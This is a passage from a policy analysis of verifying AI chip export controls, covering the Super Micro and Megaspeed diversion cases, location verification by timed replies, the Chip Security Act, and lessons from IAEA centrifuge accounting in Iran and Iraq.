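A large order can still be a reason to look more closely at the buyer. Epoch AI quotes an account of a broker who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site, but their purpose was to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed. An export control officer on the same visit might have asked why an appliance company needed 2,400 AI chips.

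A more useful check is to compare an order with what the buyer could plausibly do with it. This works better for AI chips than for spectrometers, because a large number of chips need a data centre with a lot of power, while a spectrometer needs only a bench.

### The Super Micro servers

The largest American smuggling case so far hinged on whether the buyer was a civil company or a front. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Steven Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below follows the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. These are allegations, although Sun has since pleaded guilty.

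Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Super Micro's compliance staff believed Company-1 was the end user because of false documents.

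Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth was diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, though they have not alleged that all of the servers reached China. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. At the same price per unit of computing power, the servers diverted in those few weeks would have held about 29,000 H100-equivalents, the number needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

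Screening usually depends on the seller's staff wanting to know the truth. In this case, two of the senior people who handled the customer allegedly took part in the scheme and helped falsify the documents the compliance team relied on.

Site visits did not solve the problem. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. According to prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China, and the team was looking at non-working replicas. The defendants had allegedly set up thousands of these where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. In December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas and changing the serial-number labels. EconoTimes reported that prosecutors also allege Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

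The audit counted boxes, which seemed to show that the servers were there. A better test would have been whether Company-1 could run them. The indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, alleges that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" such quantities. At the efficiency of the New Carlisle data centre, 141,000 H100-equivalents would need about 220 megawatts. Newer chips would need somewhat less, but a company without a power supply near that scale could not have been the real user. Electricity companies could have confirmed whether Company-1 had enough power, with no need to inspect the servers.

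Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that he admitted four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. Fox News reported that the company put its two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

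### Megaspeed

The evidence about Megaspeed is more ambiguous because the company, which grew out of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, operates servers for paying customers. Investigators allege that the buyer in Super Micro's case was a pass-through, but with Megaspeed they have to find out whether a working cloud company also diverted some of its chips.

The suspicion again came from comparing purchases with capacity. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online, but Nvidia's first count found about 86,000. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that American officials had also noticed the company importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. Senator Cotton's letter, which relies on newspaper reporting, also describes near-empty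 offices in Malaysia and Singapore and a Malaysian data centre where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes.

Each of these facts is more likely if the company is diverting chips than if it isn't, so together they justified an investigation. They don't prove diversion, because cloud companies often receive chips before a building is ready, and a firm that rents out servers may not need many office staff.

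The Commerce Department had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). That month, American agents and Singaporean police also checked the company's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. Megaspeed had by then been buying chips for roughly two years. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal side of the case.

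Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full census could clear the company, but investigators would have to confirm it themselves, because Megaspeed is paying for it.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence for American goods. Officials will presume that licences for these firms should be refused. The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not find that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes.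 Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws. It had earlier investigated Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

The two governments' positions are compatible. A prosecutor needs proof of a crime, but an export control office can block exports to a company because the risk is too high. An inspectorate for an AI agreement would probably also need two standards of evidence, a low one for asking questions and a much higher one for accusing a state.

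### How often a flag is right

How much a warning sign is worth also depends on how common dishonest orders are. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Suppose that a share *b* of all orders is bad, that the screen flags a share *c* of the bad orders, and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones. The share of flags that are right is then

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table shows how a screen would sort 10,000 orders if it caught 80 per cent of bad ones and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of good ones. Both rates are illustrative, and real screens may do better or worse.

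| Share of orders that are bad | Bad orders flagged | Good orders flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 15% | 1,200 | 425 | 74% |
| 3% | 240 | 485 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The screen is equally accurate in every row. The first row might resemble enquiries for rotor parts from unknown companies, where honest buyers are rare. Chip orders are probably closer to the lower rows. Epoch AI's estimate of the share of the world's AI computing power smuggled to China is roughly 3 per cent, though the share of orders may differ. At 3 per cent, two out of three flagged buyers are honest, and the screen misses 60 of the 300 bad orders.

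Flagging two honest buyers for each dishonest one is tolerable if a flag leads only to a phone call or a site visit, but not if every flag leads to a refused sale, let alone an accusation against a government. For 94 per cent of flags to be right when only 3 per cent of orders are bad, the screen could flag no more than about 0.15 per cent of good orders.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If inspectors apply another test with the same error rates to the flagged orders, and act only on those that fail both, 89 per cent of the orders they act on are bad. However, the two tests together catch only 64 per cent of bad orders.

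But checks are often not independent. In the Super Micro case, the company's audit and the government's inspection both involved looking at servers in a warehouse, and the defendants allegedly prepared the same replicas for both. A second visit of that kind adds much less than an independent check would. Checking electricity records or the bank account used to pay for the servers would probably have been better, because a dishonest buyer would have had to falsify something quite different.

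### Late-2026 licensing decisions

A licence requirement makes a government check the buyer before the goods leave, but the check may be brief. In November 2026 The New York Times found that the Commerce Department had cleared two Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even though their registered addresses were empty offices. Receptionists in the buildings had not heard of the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarised the findings and added that the companies' executives often had ties to firms that the United States had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military.

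Some firms register at one address and work at another, so an empty office does not prove that a buyer is a front company. Still, an official could have checked both the address and the executives' other companies before approving the sale. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either the department or Nvidia was doing enough to make buyers comply with their licences.

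That same month the department extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November and exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, if the exporter files reports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

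In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork for chips allegedly bound for China listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, so the shipments appeared valid when they left. An exporter now has to apply for a licence before shipping and name the user.

In the table's terms, the department has focused on a group of orders in which it expects a higher share to be bad. If 15 per cent of orders from these countries were bad, instead of 3 per cent, 74 per cent of the orders flagged by the same screen would be bad. Honest buyers there must wait for a licence because of what others did. Singapore's government responded that it was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies that used the country to evade foreign laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Smugglers may also move to a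 sixth country, but the department can then add it to the list.

The exemption for American companies makes sense in a policy aimed at China, but not in an agreement that also limited training in the United States, because China would want those companies screened too.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

All of these checks are meant to identify who will receive the goods, but someone who uses AI chips may never receive any. A customer can rent computing power from a cloud company, upload data and code, train a model on chips in another country and download the result, without buying hardware or moving anything through customs. Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba work this way, and American rules generally allowed such arrangements until November 2026.

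Centrifuge parts have no counterpart to this, because nobody can use a rotor remotely from another country. The closest thing in the nuclear industry is enrichment as a service, in which a power company pays a company such as Urenco to enrich its uranium. But the uranium has to travel to the plant and back, and inspectors can weigh it.

Remote access therefore gets around even perfect screening of chip buyers. The cloud company may be legitimate, with a real data centre, honest accounts and every chip in place. To find a forbidden training run, inspectors would have to screen its customers too, who can also use front companies.

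The November rule begins to do this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a linked whole are counted together. A data centre that already exceeds the threshold has 90 days to get a licence. The law firm says some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

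At the efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s could complete about 2.6×10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would therefore need nearly forty unlinked data centres, each just below the threshold. If the operators connected those sites to train one model, they would break the rule.

A harder problem is that the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shops and social networks show their users. Chinese companies can still rent large numbers of chips for these. The same chips can train other models, so the cloud company has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. Many customers would object to that scrutiny.

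Renting does make screening easier. An exporter usually sees a buyer once, when the order comes in, but a cloud company sees how many chips a customer uses every day and for how long. It can also cut off a customer who turns out to have lied, whereas the Canadian company could not get its spectrometers back once they had arrived in Iran.

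## Following and tracing an item after it is sold

A cloud company can monitor its customers for as long as they rent, but a hardware manufacturer usually loses track of its products once the first buyer has them. Inspectors can trace an item that has turned up in the wrong place back to its seller, or they can follow a sold item forward by checking periodically that it is still where the buyer said it would be. Nuclear investigators have mostly traced items back, because a rotor or a valve can't transmit its location. Most proposals for AI chips involve following them forward, because a chip can respond to a signal over a network.

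### Iraq's purchases, checked after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council forced Iraq to dismantle its nuclear-weapons programme. An IAEA group called the Action Team then spent years working out what Iraq had built and where the equipment had come from. According to *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001), the team obtained procurement information from Iraq and systematically checked it against supplier, commercial and intelligence records.

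The team needed records from both Iraq and its suppliers. Iraq had ordered components for 50 prototype centrifuges from four companies in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. It was also buying machine tools from some of them, and it requested the components as samples to check what a particular tool could make. A supplier's files would therefore include a drawing, a price and a delivery date, but not necessarily the part's purpose. Iraq's files would include the purpose, but Iraq had reasons to omit information. If a supplier had invoiced for more than Iraq declared, the team could ask about the difference.

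Company accounts could also reveal suspicious sales. H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people, had annual sales of about one million Deutschmarks in 1984. In 1987 it won an Iraqi contract worth 27.4 million for machines to make missile tubes, and an Iraqi company took a half share in the firm as part of a loan. Anyone who saw its books that year would have had good reason to ask what it was selling. H&H later agreed to supply a machine for making maraging steel rotors.

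Albright notes that no other country has given as detailed an account of its secret purchasing as Iraq. Iraq gave it only after losing a war, and much of the documentation came out only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Inspectors under an AI agreement could not expect that kind of access, so they would probably have to rely much more on the sellers' records.

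### The pressure transducers at Natanz

In 2008 Iran published photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring the Natanz enrichment plant. Some showed pressure transducers from MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, attached to the centrifuge cascades. A study of illicit nuclear trade by Albright and colleagues includes a picture of MKS transducers in the plant.

The photographs showed who had made the transducers but not how they had reached Iran. MKS had lawfully sold many such instruments to semiconductor factories and other buyers, so investigators needed licence applications, sales records and emails to trace the route. In 2012 American agents arrested Qiang Hu, a sales manager at the company's Chinese subsidiary. Prosecutors said that Hu and others had used export licences that named false end users, but they did not accuse MKS itself. Hu pleaded guilty and received 34 months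 in prison. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, later pleaded guilty to helping send hundreds of the transducers to Iran and received nine years.

According to prosecutors, Cheng removed the serial numbers while the instruments were in China. Even with one in hand, an inspector might not have been able to match it to a shipment. About four years passed between the photographs and the first arrest, and the plant kept running during that time.

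### Why a machined alloy is hard to trace

Steel mills give each batch of maraging steel a number, stamp or tag the bars with it, and issue a certificate that lists the composition and test results. A customer can use these records to trace a whole bar to a single melt.

When a workshop makes a thin-walled tube or a bellows, it cuts or presses away the surface markings that link the metal to its records, and much of the bar may end up as scrap. Heat treatment then changes the steel's strength and internal structure. A laboratory can still identify the grade by measuring the finished part's composition, but every mill that makes that grade aims for the same composition. Small impurities might point to one mill, or even one melt, if the laboratory has a sample to compare. Without one, the only evidence that a rotor came from a particular bar is the workshop's own records, which a secret workshop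 is unlikely to share.

### TSMC's silicon in Huawei's processors

A die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, remains much easier to identify than steel. Each manufacturer's process leaves characteristic shapes and dimensions in the transistors and wiring, which specialists can examine under a microscope to identify the maker. The layout of the circuits also identifies the chip's design.

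In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American export controls, told the US Commerce Department about the finding. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

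In response, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the Entity List and told contract chipmakers to presume that a large, advanced chip needs a licence unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

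The teardown of a single processor was enough to show that chips had been diverted, but it came late, and nobody could recover them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chip dies from TSMC through front companies. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two such dies and is about four-fifths as fast as an H100. Two million dies would therefore provide the computing power of roughly 800,000 H100s, before any losses in packaging. That is enough for more than 25 hidden runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

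TSMC also had the design file all along. A contract manufacturer can therefore trace a found chip to an order very quickly, even though the order may have looked like ordinary business.

### How a chip proves which chip it is

Following chips forward should reveal a diversion sooner. The method that most researchers favour is location verification by timed replies, usually called ping-based or delay-based verification. It has five steps:

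1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and keeps a matching public key. The public key can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
2. A "landmark" server, whose position the inspectors know, sends the chip a random number that it has not used before.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends the signature back.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key. A correct one shows that the holder of that chip's key has answered, and the fresh number means that the answer can't be an old recording.
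5. The server measures how long the whole exchange took.

The first four steps are a form of attestation, in which a chip proves its identity, and often the state of its software, to someone far away. Nvidia already sells this feature to customers who want to be sure their data is on a genuine, properly configured chip. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, as saying that Nvidia's key is on the die, so it is very hard to remove.

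The identity check would have mattered in the Super Micro case because a replica server with a copied label can pass a visual count but has no key to sign with.

### What a reply time rules out

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a reply arrives after *t* seconds, the signal has gone out and back in that time, so the chip's distance *d* from the server can be at most

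*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. It is probably much closer, because it needs time to compute the signature and cables rarely run straight. If the chip took 2 milliseconds to answer, the signal travelled for only 8, and the true limit is 800 kilometres. The server can safely ignore unknown delays, since they only make its estimate of the limit too high.

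Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a signed reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. A reply from Hainan, the Chinese island province nearly 2,000 kilometres to the north, would take about 20 milliseconds. The chip can't be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland, because even at the vacuum speed of light a signal could travel only 1,500 kilometres each way in 10 milliseconds. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

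The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border, which leaves little time for ordinary network delays. CAIS Action Fund, which backs the main American bill on the subject, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres) in *The Chip Security Act*. That corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds, so it presumably requires a nearby landmark and a good connection.

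A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one may be caused by distance, a busy network or deliberate delay. Delay can only make a chip look farther away, so a smuggler can't use it to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. According to AI Frontiers, slowed replies would produce a very wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which regulators could treat as a warning sign.

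A missing reply is harder to interpret. A chip that has moved to a hidden data centre will probably stop replying, but so will one that is broken, unplugged, in a box or on a network with no outside connection. CSIS adds that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. If a million exported chips were enrolled and 1 per cent were silent in a given week for innocent reasons, inspectors would have 10,000 silent chips to explain. A diverted batch of 2,000 would then make up one-sixth of all silent chips. It would be easier to notice if all 2,000 belonged to one buyer and went silent together.

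To verify a chip's location, the server also needs a chip register or some other record of where each chip belongs. A reply from Malaysia is suspicious only if the chip should be somewhere else, such as Texas.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough evaluation so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judge each method on its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

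In an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained the results of a comparison of physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and geolocation based on timed replies met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some were also less accurate or harder to verify. Satellite positioning signals, for example, often don't reach inside a data centre and are fairly easy to fake, as other researchers have also found. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that the people at the site can stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

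The CSET researchers compared the two remaining methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This result depends on the range of assumptions in the model, and nobody has yet run a system of this kind on the whole exported stock. The researchers prefer a centralised system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up its leads.

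They expect a location verification system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would help enforcement by generating leads and by forcing smugglers to spend money on evading it, which would deter some smuggling, though Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much. They also warn that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention and that limit its net value. Their endorsement is qualified and noticeably less enthusiastic than most advocacy for the idea.

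Their recommendations mostly concern who should be responsible for what:

- At first, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, should let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. After a test period it could require the best one or keep the choice open.
- A single body should know where each chip is meant to be and report when it isn't there, even after several resales. This could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party.
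- A third party that the bureau has certified should run the landmark and reporting servers, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest.

Making one body responsible for each chip's whereabouts would address the weakness that Nvidia's search for Megaspeed's chips exposed.

### What it would cost

IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* gave a much lower estimate, finding that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS estimates under $1 million for updating the chips' built-in software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $25,000 per server.

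Over three years, the servers alone would cost 7 to 38 times the whole IAPS estimate. The difference probably comes mainly from how many landmarks are needed and whether they are rented. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network around the countries where smuggling is most likely could be smaller and cheaper.

Either amount is small compared with the value of the goods. Megaspeed's imports imply a price of about $34,000 a chip, so the most expensive network would cost less per year than 400 chips. Staff would probably cost more, because someone has to find out why a few thousand chips in Malaysia have stopped responding. The Bureau of Industry and Security already has too few people for its current inspections.

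### Physical fingerprints

All of this relies on the key staying secret. If someone with physical access to a chip extracted its key, another machine could answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, ICML 2026) proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, since no two chips leave the factory exactly alike. In small tests, a prototype recognised individual chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

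It is too early to know whether fingerprinting will work for millions of chips, some of them years old and running hot. Identifying an unknown chip is also harder than confirming a chip's expected identity, because it requires comparing the fingerprint with every record instead of just one. If one comparison in 100,000 gave a false match, a search through a million records would return about ten wrong chips. Even with a list of ten candidates, though, a chip would be much easier to trace back than a transducer without a serial number.

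Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another proposal, which uses no landmarks. Systems keep checking whether their neighbours are still there. This can show that a group of machines has stayed together, so a smuggler would have to move all of them at once to avoid notice. It can't show where the group is, so it might appeal to buyers who don't want to reveal a location.

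### Trackers in shipments

IAPS notes that timed replies give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before the chip is installed. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China at this stage. American authorities have tried to cover part of this gap by hiding location trackers in selected shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. A Reuters report, quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), revealed the practice, which involved products from companies including Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD.

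A tracker can reveal an unexpected route while the goods are still moving, and may lead investigators to the next warehouse. But it follows the packaging or the server, not the chip, and it stops being useful once somebody finds it or repacks the goods. It is a tool for investigating suspects, much like the intelligence work that led to the *BBC China*. It would work poorly in an agreement between rivals, because a government that found another country's hidden tracker in its servers would be unlikely to see it as verification.

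### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to make some form of location check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House the following week. The original bill would have required advanced AI chips for export to have location verification within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also have studied further security features, which the government could then make compulsory within two years.

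The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be timed replies or more traditional "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects to the word "periodic" because scheduled inspections give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The replicas allegedly prepared for inspections in the Super Micro case support this criticism.

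By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for including it in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach it, along with separate bills on chip sales to China and chipmaking tools. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the requirement would take effect by about the end of 2027.

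Nvidia has begun to act before the law requires it to. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The rule seems meant for customers like Megaspeed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the company's chief executive told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Under Nvidia's rule, however, the seller chooses which customers to monitor and supplies the monitoring software, which is the conflict of interest that the CSET researchers wanted a third party to remove.

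### Industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the account. The CAIS Action Fund says working prototypes already run on H100s. The objection that tracking is infeasible therefore looks weak, at least for chips with an internet connection, although tracking is still untested at full scale.

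Timed replies use a key and a network connection that the chips already have, so adding them would take a software update rather than a new chip design. Petrie, who used to write such software at Intel, thinks the update would not be much work. Critics quoted by CSIS argue that a short deadline would be unrealistic because new chip features take two to three years to design and validate, which would be true of new hardware.

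Reply times can help reveal a chip's location even when a proxy or virtual private network disguises its internet address. An intermediary without the chip's key has to forward the location check to the real chip and wait for the answer, and the extra distance lengthens the reply time. Some critics also expect smugglers to hide chips this way, and their objection is much stronger if somebody has extracted the key, which is why fingerprints are worth studying.

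Many secure data centres have no outside connection, which is a practical problem. The bill's supporters reply that these sites could use on-site audits, or certification by an American company that controls the chips. This answers the legal point, but some of the most sensitive clusters would go back to the slower and more expensive method.

The dispute over security is partly about trust. Hoefer (2025) warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that chips that "call home" would give attackers a new way in and could expose sensitive locations. Opponents often mention the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that would have let it read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund responds that timed replies reveal nothing about what a chip is computing, and that the bill's text rules out a kill-switch requirement. The Clipper comparison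 seems overdrawn, since measuring a delay requires no access to anybody's data. Foreign buyers may still prefer hardware without an American check in it, and China has already objected to the idea.

Industry groups also fear losing sales to foreign competitors. Supporters expect the opposite, because the United States could export more freely to countries such as Malaysia if it could check where the chips went. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether the government, which tightened its licence rules in November 2026, relaxes them in return.

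The hardest objection to answer is that a chip's location doesn't show how it is being used. Hoefer points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters accept that the bill verifies where chips are, not what they compute, and for an export control that is often sufficient. An agreement to limit training would also have to verify what chips compute, because a chip could stay at its registered address, respond to every signal within a millisecond and still be used for a forbidden training run.

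## Keeping a full count of the items in existence

Location verification can only check chips that somebody has listed. If a list covered every chip in existence, inspectors would no longer have to pick out suspicious purchases. They could compare the list with the chips they found and ask the owner about any that were missing.

In principle, a complete count is stronger than watching trade because it can detect diversions that a large legal trade would hide. The 29,000 chips for a forbidden run are hard to notice among millions of sales, but an accurate count would show that they were missing. A count also covers violations that involve no purchase, such as an owner moving part of its existing stock to a secret site. Any item that inspectors find off the list is itself a violation.

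Inspectors take the owner's first declaration, add whatever the owner has since made or imported, subtract whatever it has exported or scrapped, and compare the result with what is there. This arithmetic is simple, but getting trustworthy figures is much harder. If the owner leaves an item out of the first declaration, it will never show up as missing. Somebody other than the owner must be able to check the production and disposal records, and inspectors have to visit often enough to know that the listed items exist. Monitoring also has to be continuous, because an owner that nobody watches for six months could make a thousand items and list none of them.

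### Rotor tubes and bellows in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal, which the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed, set up a count of this kind for Iran's rotor tubes and bellows. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all these parts, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report all later changes. Inspectors could count the parts and number them individually. These measures were to last 20 years, five years longer than the deal's cap on enriched uranium.

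Iran also had to declare where it made the parts and which metal-forming and fibre-winding machines it used, and the IAEA could monitor those machines continuously. Inspectors could therefore compare the number of rotors the workshops had produced with the number in the inventory. To hide a rotor, Iran would have had to falsify both numbers or build a secret workshop.

Centrifuges sometimes crash, so an owner could hide a working machine by reporting it as crashed. The Iran nuclear deal addressed this by requiring Iran to take replacements from a monitored store of surplus IR-1s. Iran could make new IR-1s only if the store fell to 500 machines or fewer. Even then, it could only replace losses, because production could not exceed the average crash rate or bring the store above 500.

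All this was cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of monitoring the deal, and of inspectors' wider access under the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year, enough to buy a few hundred AI chips.

### How the IAEA lost count

In May 2019, a year after the United States left the deal, Iran began dropping its commitments step by step. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

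Under a temporary agreement, the cameras kept running and Iran kept the recordings, which it was to hand over at an unspecified later date, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). This was sensible, since inspectors could have used the recordings to fill the gap afterwards. But the last extension of the agreement expired on 24 June 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed all the equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal, and by then inspectors had not seen any footage from the workshops for more than a year.

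The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, "which it will not be possible to restore". Inspectors could still measure Iran's enriched uranium until June 2025, but the IAEA says that the gap in its knowledge since then "urgently needs to be addressed", which implies that this gap could still be addressed.

In 2024, IAEA inspectors at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, watched trucks bring in IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's advanced types. They expected the delivery, because Iran had told the agency that it would install hundreds more of the machines there. But they had no idea where the centrifuges had come from, according to an official cited in Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots*. They could count the machines that arrived but not the others that the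 same workshops had made. By mid-2025 the IAEA knew of a little over 20,000 centrifuges at Iran's declared plants and did not know how many more were elsewhere.

Even a small share of centrifuges kept outside the declared plants could matter a great deal. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) cites an estimate by Iran Watch, a research project that follows Iran's weapons programmes. If Iran's workshops made 10 per cent more machines than its declared plants received from February 2021 to May 2025, Iran would have more than 1,300 unaccounted-for advanced centrifuges. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the true figure could be zero. But if each of those machines delivered 5 SWU a year, they could produce more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year from natural uranium. They would need far less time if Iran fed them the 60 per cent enriched uranium it already had.

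### The position at the end of 2026

The wars of 2025 and 2026 made the count much worse. Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 hit three places where Iran made centrifuge parts: a research centre in Tehran and workshops at Karaj and Isfahan. The strikes presumably reduced Iran's ability to make new rotors, but they also destroyed evidence of how many it had made.

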